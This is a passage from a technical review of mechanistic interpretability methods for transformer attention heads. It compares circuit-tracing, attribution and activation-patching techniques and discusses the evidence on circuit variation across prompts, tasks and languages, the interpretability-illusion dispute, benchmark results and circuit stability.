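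Newer transcoders reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures what share of the input tokens' influence on the prediction avoids error nodes altogether. Over 100 prompts, its best design raised this share by 0.04 over a standard design with the same number of active features.

Even slightly inaccurate labels can mislead. For the head that joins the two tokens of a year, the features' labels suggest a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each of these years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

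QK attributions also leave out the competition between sources in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for all the competing tokens, but must search them by hand for the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues still examine one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise.

Suppose such a head gives scaled scores of 6 to tokens of the first kind, 3 to tokens of the second kind and 0 to all others. In a text with one token of the second kind and one other token, the token of the second kind gets an attention weight of 0.95. Adding a token of the first kind lowers that weight to 0.05, but the attributions for its score are the same in both texts.

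## How the same heads serve different prompts, tasks and languages

Most published circuits describe a whole task, such as finding the indirect object. ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so researchers can use it to check whether a model solves the same task the same way on every prompt.

### Comparing circuits prompt by prompt

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 indirect object prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders. The answer is the first of the two names in one order, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second in the other, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The researchers traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly.

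They treated a circuit as a set of pairs, each made up of an edge and a singular direction that its signal uses. By their count, GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges into its heads and 64 directions for each, which gives 658,944 possible pairs. The Jaccard distance between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the share of their combined pairs that they do not have in common:

$$d(A,B) = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

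If two circuits have 150 pairs each and share 100 of them, they contain 200 distinct pairs between them, so their distance is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then starts with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

The circuits grouped differently in each of the three models. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly into two groups by name order, and wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the two name orders tended to separate, but several groups mixed both orders and wordings.

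When Franco and colleagues compared only which heads and MLPs each circuit contained, the groups were less distinct. Much of the variation between prompts is therefore in the connections and directions, which a list of heads leaves out.

Separate groups can still use nearly the same algorithm. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". Most signals matched almost one to one, with the same heads handling different names. Head 4.5 helps detect the repeated name in both prompts, but in the second, which contains "to" twice, it is also active at the repeated "to". They think the model needs this to tell the two uses of "to" apart. A simpler possibility is that the head responds to any repeated word. The Jaccard distance would count the extra connections either way, because it weights every pair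 equally, however little it affects the answer.

### Opposed signals into one name mover

To find out how GPT-2 small's circuits for the two name orders differ, Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that group. For each head, they added up the incoming signals at the destination token, rescaled the sum to length 1, and compared the resulting vectors from the two circuits by cosine similarity.

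Many heads received similar signals in both, but name mover 9.9 did not. The cosine between its two destination-side sums was negative, although both signals arrive at the same word, the final "to". The cosine on the source side was close to zero.

The signals' descriptions suggest how the head finds the answer in each case. When the answer comes second, as "Kelly" does in the example above, the head follows these steps.

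1. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that marks it as the second item in a parallel pair.
2. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends from the final "to" to the repeated "Jack", and writes the matching signal at "to".
3. Head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match, and copies the name.

This can't work for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer, "Justin", is the first item. On this prompt, head 9.9 relies on signals with vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token" and one about tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

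Both circuits also use a signal for proper nouns. Five MLPs write it at the answer name, and the final "to" carries a matching signal. The match makes heads 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to that name.

The "second item" signal appears when the answer is second but not when it is first, which gives some support to its description. But the comparison covers only one representative prompt per name order. Franco and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of two mechanisms, one for second items and one for broader structural matching.

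Part of the difference may simply be a change of sign. Merullo and colleagues had found that an S-inhibition head can steer name mover 9.9 away from the first or the second name by writing in opposite directions along the same line. Reversing the names would then reverse the signal, which should give a negative cosine. But the clustering ignores the sign of a signal, so a reversal alone would not have split the prompts into two groups. The two name orders must also differ in which connections or directions the model uses.

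### What an average over prompts hides

Wang and colleagues averaged the effects of path patching over many prompts. This can identify a head that helps in both name orders, but it doesn't show that the head receives opposite signals in the two orders. If researchers averaged the signals themselves, a signal of +1 in half the prompts and −1 in the other half would average to zero.

Similarly, a list of edges compiled across prompts can fail to describe what the model does on any one of them. Suppose every prompt uses the same three edges, prompts with the answer first use five others, and prompts with the answer second use a different five, so each prompt uses eight. If the two orders are equally common, keeping only edges that occur in more than two-thirds of prompts leaves three, too few for any prompt. Keeping those that occur in at least a third leaves 13, more than any prompt uses.

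Averages can also make such a circuit look accurate. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt, and the circuit has 5.5 on half of them and 1.5 on the rest, both average 3.5. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure would show no gap, even though the circuit is off by 2 on every prompt. Measuring the size of the gap on each prompt before averaging would reveal the error.

### The same task in four languages

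Changing the language alters a prompt much more than changing a few words. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 indirect object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts used four wordings, matched across languages, and both name orders. They traced mGPT, a multilingual GPT-style model, and Gemma-2 2B.

Both models used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages, but the signals varied more. In mGPT, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals must be shared between languages while others are specific to one. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits grouped by language but not by name order.

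In mGPT, Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others, which suggested that related languages share more signals. To test this, the researchers matched prompts by wording and name order and calculated the average Jaccard distance for each pair of languages. They then compared these averages with the distances between languages in URIEL+, a database of language properties.

| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
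|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Genetic distance here means how distantly two languages are related by descent. In Gemma-2 2B, the researchers found no significant correlation with four other types of distance, including geographic distance and differences in speech sounds.

Four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. The pairs are not independent, since each language appears in three of them. English is the only one of the four that isn't a Romance language, so the three pairs that include it are the most distant by descent. The correlation with genetic distance could therefore mostly reflect a difference between English and the other three. Adding more language families would test this.

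It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the language itself, because translation also changes the wording. For example, the Spanish prompts include the pronoun "le" before the verb ("le dio una bebida a"), which has no counterpart in the English ones. In Pythia-160M, rewording prompts within English is enough to make the circuits differ.

### Heads shared between tasks

Different tasks can also share heads. Interventions in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* gave evidence that the indirect object task shares computational steps with a task in which the model names the colour of an object from a list. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites this result and work by Nainani and colleagues, who found that variants of the indirect object prompt reuse the known circuit with additional input edges. The 2026 paper cautions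 against assuming that reuse, or its absence, in one setting will carry over to another.

How much two circuits overlap depends on whether researchers count whole components or the features inside them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of several tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, and 17 components appeared in every circuit. Fourteen were MLPs and three were heads. Two of those heads attended to the words that mattered for each task. But an MLP or a head can contain many features, so two tasks that use different features of one component will appear to share it.

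*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words selected different heads but repeatedly found a common core whose effect carried over from one type of relation to another.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that when tasks share a head, it may respond to different information in each task, and its output may affect later components differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads whose output corresponds to words that describe the task. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, and the shared heads produced the same output in both cases. Similar tasks shared many of the heads. Unrelated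 tasks often used different heads, and when they did share one, its output often differed.

These results make it risky to give a head one fixed role. Researchers often assign a role when removing a head's activation damages a behaviour, restoring it repairs the damage, and the activation encodes information about the task. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) also tested whether copying the activation into a different prompt made the model carry out the same computation there. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the roughly eight combinations of model and computation that got the full test, the computation did not transfer cleanly.

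### Several sets of heads that are each sufficient

If many heads can take part in a task, there may be more than one set that is enough to do it. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for such sets by multiplying every head's output by a learned gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head alone and a gate of 0 removes it. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts the gates to minimise

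$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h g(G_h).$$

The left-hand sum measures how well the gated model predicts the correct text $y$ after prompt $x$. The function $g$ increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ rewards keeping heads and a negative $\lambda$ rewards removing them. The $\lambda$ term is small, so it matters mainly for heads that have little effect on the task. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates once with each sign of $\lambda$ and classified heads by comparing the results.

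| Role | Gate when training favours keeping heads | Gate when training favours removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high |
| Interfering | low | low |
| Irrelevant | high | low |

The method needs no counterfactual prompts, so it also works on tasks such as multi-step mathematics, where matching pairs of prompts are hard to write. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds for each model and task. The table gives the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 for facilitation, with ranges across the four models.

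| Task | Average | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6 | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 |
| Common sense | 27.4 | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 |
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 |

On the syntax task, about a quarter of the heads were enough, but the set of heads usually differed between runs. About 70% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, compared with the 95% or so expected if each run had picked its heads at random. The choice was therefore not random, though it was far from fixed. Mathematics had a larger set of heads that stayed the same across runs.

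The variation makes sense if heads can replace one another. Suppose a task needs either head A or head B. When training favours removing heads, one run may keep A and another may keep B. Each head then looks facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the other, although the model has not changed. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For example, backup name movers matter mainly after the main name movers have been removed.

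The gates show which reduced models can do the task, not which heads the intact model relies on. The intact model might use A and B together on every prompt. Closing a gate also zero-ablates the head, so some heads may seem necessary only because removing them disrupts later heads.

In another experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researchers trained gates to preserve a task when the prompt gave instructions but destroy it when the prompt gave examples, or the reverse. They trained the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth. In the test on turning singular nouns into plurals, gates that removed instruction-following lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Gates meant to do the opposite lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions.

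Performance with the preserved type of prompt held up on three of the six tasks for instructions and four for examples. Some heads are therefore necessary for one type of prompt but not the other. This is compatible with the 73% overlap between instructions and examples, because the gates are trained to find what the two don't share.

### Heads that rest on the first token

A head that is useful for one task may contribute nothing to another. But softmax makes its attention weights sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. One of the three heads shared by all tasks in Llama-3.2-3B did this, giving the first token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt.

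*The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes a head in GPT-2 that normally attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "red" to "blue" and "green". If the text contains no such word, the head attends to the first token. The same scoring rule produces both behaviors, as long as the first token scores well above unrelated words and well below matching ones.

High attention to a sink, such as the first token, isn't enough to show that a head is idle, because the head may still copy enough from it to change the residual stream. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore measured the size of heads' values and outputs as well as their attention weights in 14 models. It also set the outputs of apparently inactive heads to zero and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

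Researchers also disagree about what sinks are for. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) treats attention to sinks in Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads as abstention and leaves it out when counting what the heads do. *Attention Sinks* (2025) reviews the ideas that sinks turn heads off and that they keep tokens' vectors from becoming too similar, and argues that neither explains why sinks also form at later tokens. It proposes instead that a sink tags the tokens that attend to it by giving them all the same content, which later components could use to recognise them as a group.

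Franco and Crovella used attention-causal communication to look for what makes heads attend to the attention sink. On the indirect object task, they found low-dimensional signals responsible for this, which they call control signals. These signals are at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B. They also report a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads, which would be expected if many heads respond to the same control signals.

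A signal written at the first token stays the same however the text continues, because that token can't receive information from later ones. The signal can make a head attend to the first token by default, but whether the head attends elsewhere must depend on the destination's query or the other sources' keys. A signal at the destination can differ from token to token, so it could make a head attend to the first token at one word and elsewhere at the next.

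Control signals could explain how a head drops out of a circuit without any change in its weights. They are easy to miss. For example, Franco and Crovella's 2024 method skipped every case where a head attended mainly to the first token, so it could not trace what kept the head inactive.

### Models trained with most weights at zero

Circuits in ordinary models may overlap because the tasks require it, or because nothing in training keeps them apart. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) tested this by training transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each component can read from and write to only a few others.

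For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without forced zeros) that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance. This is a demanding test because a model with several sufficient circuits, like those that Nam and colleagues describe, could still perform the task using another one.

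Much of the tangle in dense models' circuits is therefore unnecessary for simple behaviours. But the two models were matched on how well they predict text, and a sparse model has to be larger to match a dense one, because forcing more weights to zero at a given size makes a model less capable. The OpenAI researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Dense models may reuse components partly because it lets them do more with the same number of weights. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that reuse might also help a model generalise, since the same retrieval operation can work in new contexts.

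*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones.

Because a readable sparse model doesn't by itself explain an existing dense one, the OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the residual streams of a sparse model and an existing dense model. Training required a model combining layers from both to predict text well. A bridge could let researchers find a circuit in the sparse model and test the corresponding change in the dense one.

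## When a large contribution is not a cause, and how far methods agree

Researchers make three kinds of claim about an edge: that the writer contributes to the reader's input, that removing this contribution changes the reader, and that removing it changes the model's answer. Removing a large contribution may not change the reader, and even if it does, the model's answer may stay the same.

Suppose a head chooses between "Mary" and one other token, with scaled scores of 8 and 0, and a writer supplied 4 of the 8. Removing the writer's share lowers the attention weight on "Mary" only from 0.9997 to 0.98. If the score for "Mary" was instead 4 and the writer supplied all of it, removing that share lowers the weight from 0.98 to 0.50. Even then, the model's output may barely change. If the head adds twice its attention weight on "Mary" to the logit difference, its contribution falls by 0.96, but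 a backup head that responds by adding 0.9 would offset all but 0.06 of that drop.

### How UNPACK divides credit

The clearest evidence that contribution and cause differ comes from UNPACK, the tracing method that Chen and colleagues built on their measure of connection strength. UNPACK holds attention weights and neuron activations fixed and passes credit for a prediction backwards through the model. It needs one ordinary run of the model and no gradients.

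1. Each component starts with its direct contribution to the chosen logit or logit difference.
2. A head's credit goes to the source tokens it read, and an MLP's to its neurons. Each gets a share in proportion to how much it added along the direction of the component's actual output.
3. For a head, each source's credit splits into three equal parts, for queries, keys and values. Each part goes to earlier components in proportion to what they added to the score or to the value.
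4. The steps repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

For example, if a name mover has a credit of 3 for "Mary", its query, key and value routes each get 1. An S-inhibition head that supplied 40% of the query side of the score then gets 0.4. The equal split is a convention, so UNPACK can rank writers within one route but can't show that a head depends more on its queries than on its values.

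To limit the shares when contributions nearly cancel, Chen and colleagues keep the denominator at or above 80% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. With contributions of 5 and −4, the denominator is 7.2 instead of 1, so the shares are 69% and −56%. These add up to 14%, so most of the credit is lost at that step. Without a limit, UNPACK's ranking of input tokens was about as good as chance in a small test.

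In Pythia models, the rank correlations between connection strength and ablation damage were 0.72 to 0.86 for influence on later attention layers and 0.86 to 0.96 for influence on later MLPs, based on 56 to 156 components per model. Chen and colleagues calculated the strengths before dividing any credit backward, so the correlations support the strength measure but don't test the backward division of credit.

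Recovering known edges in the indirect object circuit tests the credit more directly. UNPACK found S-inhibition heads through the name movers' queries and previous-token heads through the induction heads' keys, as path patching had. But this result came from a ranking that left out the heads in layer 0. When they were included, the median rank of the best S-inhibition head fell from first to third, and that of the best previous-token head from third to seventh.

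### High credit on every prompt

Chen and colleagues ran UNPACK on matched control prompts to find out why layer-0 heads rank so high. These prompts contain three unrelated names and none repeats, so the model has no indirect object to find. The table shows the average share of credit that five heads in GPT-2 small received when the trace started from the S-inhibition heads.

| Head | Known role | Indirect object prompts | Control prompts |
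|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | induction | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 1.8 | none in this circuit | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| 0.11 | none in this circuit | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | duplicate-token | 10.8% | 14.7% |

Heads 3.0 and 5.5 lose over 90% of their credit on control prompts, which remove the task. Head 0.11 gets more credit than either on the task prompts but keeps it on the controls. Chen and colleagues compare such heads to a bias term, which adds much the same thing whatever the prompt. Head 1.8 behaves like head 0.11, so the pattern isn't confined to layer 0.

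The way UNPACK divides scores may be partly responsible. It credits a writer with what that writer added to one source's score, without subtracting what the writer added to the other sources' scores. A writer that raises every source's score equally therefore gets credit under UNPACK but not under the strength measure.

The control can also mislead. Path patching identified head 0.1 as a duplicate-token head, yet its credit rises on prompts without duplicates. A head that writes a large output on every prompt can still write a different one when a name repeats, and the size of its credit would not show the difference.

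Some tasks have no suitable control. On the year-completion task, Chen and colleagues recovered connections such as the one from MLP 8 to MLP 9, but they could not separate task-specific credit from constant credit in the same way.

### Information flow routes

Information flow routes, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita introduced in 2024, also trace a prediction without a counterfactual. The method scores a write $z$ by its closeness to the total $y$ that it helped to form:

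$$\text{score} = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z-y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. The reader's weights play no part in this formula. In the earlier example with three dimensions, head A wrote $(2,0,0)$, head B wrote $(0,1,3)$, and the reader responded only to the first coordinate. The total is $(2,1,3)$, so A's score is $6-4=2$ and B's is $6-2=4$. B therefore gets twice as much credit as A, although only A affected the reader.

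Scores from information flow routes are never negative and don't depend on which token the researcher wants to explain. Chen and colleagues tested the consequences on prompts with three unrelated names. Information flow routes gave the third name 7.2% of the credit whether the model was predicting that name or another one. UNPACK gave it 23.9% when the model was predicting that name and 8.7% when it was predicting another, so only UNPACK detected copying.

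The two methods scored almost the same on a common test. Chen and colleagues deleted input tokens from 300 sentences, starting with either the tokens each method ranked most important or those it ranked least important, and measured the gap between the resulting probabilities. The average gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes and about zero for a random order. Two methods can therefore agree on which words matter but disagree on how those words affect the prediction.

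### A direction that works without being used

Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a single direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

For a state $h$, a state $h'$ from another prompt and a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched state is

$$h + \big((h'-h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

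A network that copies a number illustrates the problem. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. This is exactly the output we would expect if $v$ carried the number, but the patch leaves the third value unchanged. The difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction has activated the dormant direction.

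This can happen in MLPs because many dimensions of their activations are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, because the MLP's write has only 768 entries. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the indirect object circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the intended effect on the answer. For comparison, they trained another direction on the residual stream after layer 8. All patches came from prompts with the two names in the opposite order.

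| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The stream direction passes both tests. Its disconnected part is the part that the name movers' queries can't read. The S-inhibition heads write to the stream direction, which has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

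Makelov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training can create an effect. As a control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect on the answer.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's states generally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction can also have a disconnected part.

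Their main example is the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along that vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

The result depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. Wu and colleagues left it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss larger. But it also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, which keeps 40% without rescaling. The test fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling, because the network's output depends on only one direction in total. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's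 output can vary along up to 768 directions, so the test can be informative there.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they treat as a null result. The logit difference can halve without changing the model's answer, for example when the probability of one name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial shifts matter because several components often share a signal, and that three components with this effect could together flip the answer.

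Wu and colleagues' own results support that argument. In layer 8, no single head's trained direction flipped any answers, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together flipped fewer than 20%. Counting flipped answers for head 8.6 alone would therefore make this S-inhibition head look irrelevant.

Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only show that patching can force a chosen answer.

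### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make part of the dispute measurable. They compare the effect of patching a trained direction with that of patching the entire state at the same place, which involves no training. The entire state includes that direction, so a larger effect from the direction alone needs an explanation.

For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the output is the sum of two coordinates and the state changes by $(3,-1)$. The whole change adds 2, but patching only the first coordinate adds 3. In general, if $\Delta$ is the change in the state and $g$ is the output's gradient, the largest effect of any single direction is

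$$\tfrac12\big(g\cdot\Delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big).$$

Here that is about 3.2. If $g$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, the whole change has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect. The misleading MLP direction resembles this case.

Training for a larger effect pushes a direction towards this maximum. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the final state of the residual stream on prompts about film reviews. Patching only along a DAS direction trained to make the other answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of patching the whole state. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess.

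In earlier layers, much of a trained direction's effect beyond that of the whole state runs through attention. At one word in layer 10, replacing the state along a trained direction had 86% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt, while replacing the whole state had 10%. Freezing later attention weights removed 89% of the direction's effect. The direction apparently changed where later heads attended in a way that the natural state did not.

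This comparison doesn't settle which directions are faithful. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole-vector patch (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that patching the whole state doesn't produce is an illusion or a latent ability of the network. But a larger effect alone is no longer reasonable evidence of a better direction.

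*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which researchers know whether an intervention works for the wrong reason, and uses them to score methods for detecting such interventions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by choosing subspaces that vary nearly independently, without training them for a large effect. Singular directions also need no such training, because they are computed from the weights, but researchers who test many and report the strongest can still overstate an effect.

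### Scores on a shared benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods on the same models, tasks and counterfactual prompts. For a circuit $C$, the full model $M$ and a model with every component ablated, $\varnothing$, it defines faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. The benchmark measures $f$ for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, then combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. A method with $f=1.2$ at every size would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2.

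The table gives CMD scores for two tasks from the original benchmark and the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on that benchmark. The last two rows come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
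| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Information flow routes did better than random edges in eight of the benchmark's 11 combinations of model and task, and worse in the other three. Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching was too slow to run on as many prompts, and because the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

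The filtering method resamples the prompts and discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign. It worked well on most tasks but did worse than plain edge attribution patching on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 (lower is better). Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure.

A circuit can also get a high CPR by overshooting the model's logit difference. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, averaging four methods gave the highest CPR, 2.43, so the resulting circuits had on average well over twice the model's logit difference. Leaving out heads that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers, would help produce such a score but would make the circuit a worse description of the model.

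Neither measure directly tests whether a method finds the right edges. To test that, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known indirect object circuit and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance is about 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.71 to 0.81 depending on the version, information flow routes scored 0.71, and exact patching scored only 0.28. Edge attribution patching with average activations scored 0.78, although it had a poor CMD of 0.29 on the same task in GPT-2 small. This is one artificial model, but a method that reproduces an output well evidently doesn't necessarily find the right edges.

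### How stable the circuits are

Benchmark scores and most circuits average over prompts, which hides how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small by calculating the exact effect of patching every edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to the existing variation between prompts.

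They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.80 for paraphrased prompts and 0.79 for newly generated datasets, so both changed the circuits less than resampling did.

A method's settings can affect which circuit it finds more than the data does. On the year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of 10, and the two shared only three edges. The circuits disagreed with the full model's answer about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their performance gives no reason to prefer one set of edges over the other.

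The results for the indirect object task in that model are less informative because all the circuits being compared failed, each disagreeing with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The Jaccard index also gives marginal and essential edges equal weight. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits could share a stable core even if their peripheral edges change.

Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between prompts. GPT-2 small uses different connections for the two name orders, so a resample with more prompts in one order could change which edges pass the threshold. The choice of counterfactual also affects which circuit is found. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompts with random noise, the circuits changed with the amount of noise.

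*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the prompts on which a published circuit differs most from the full model, measured by the KL divergence between their predictions. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both failed to match the model on a significant fraction of ordinary task prompts, which their good average scores had hidden.

### What to report about an edge

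These results suggest what information a reader needs to judge a claimed connection. The table uses the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9 as an example.

| Evidence | What to give for this edge |
|---|---|
| Contribution | what 8.6 adds to the score of "Mary" relative to the other tokens, on task prompts and on matched prompts with no repeated name |
| Intervention | the counterfactual prompts, and which heads, MLPs and LayerNorm scales stayed fixed |
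| Effect on the reader | the change in 9.9's attention to each name |
| Effect on the answer | the change in logit difference, with a confidence interval and the same change for random heads in the same layer |
| Variation | the spread across prompts, separately for each name order, and the worst cases |
| Stability | how often the edge reappears when the prompts are resampled or the method's settings change |
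| Trained direction, if used | its effect on new prompts, next to that of patching the whole state at the same place |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The average EAP-IG circuit in their study falls well short of that standard.
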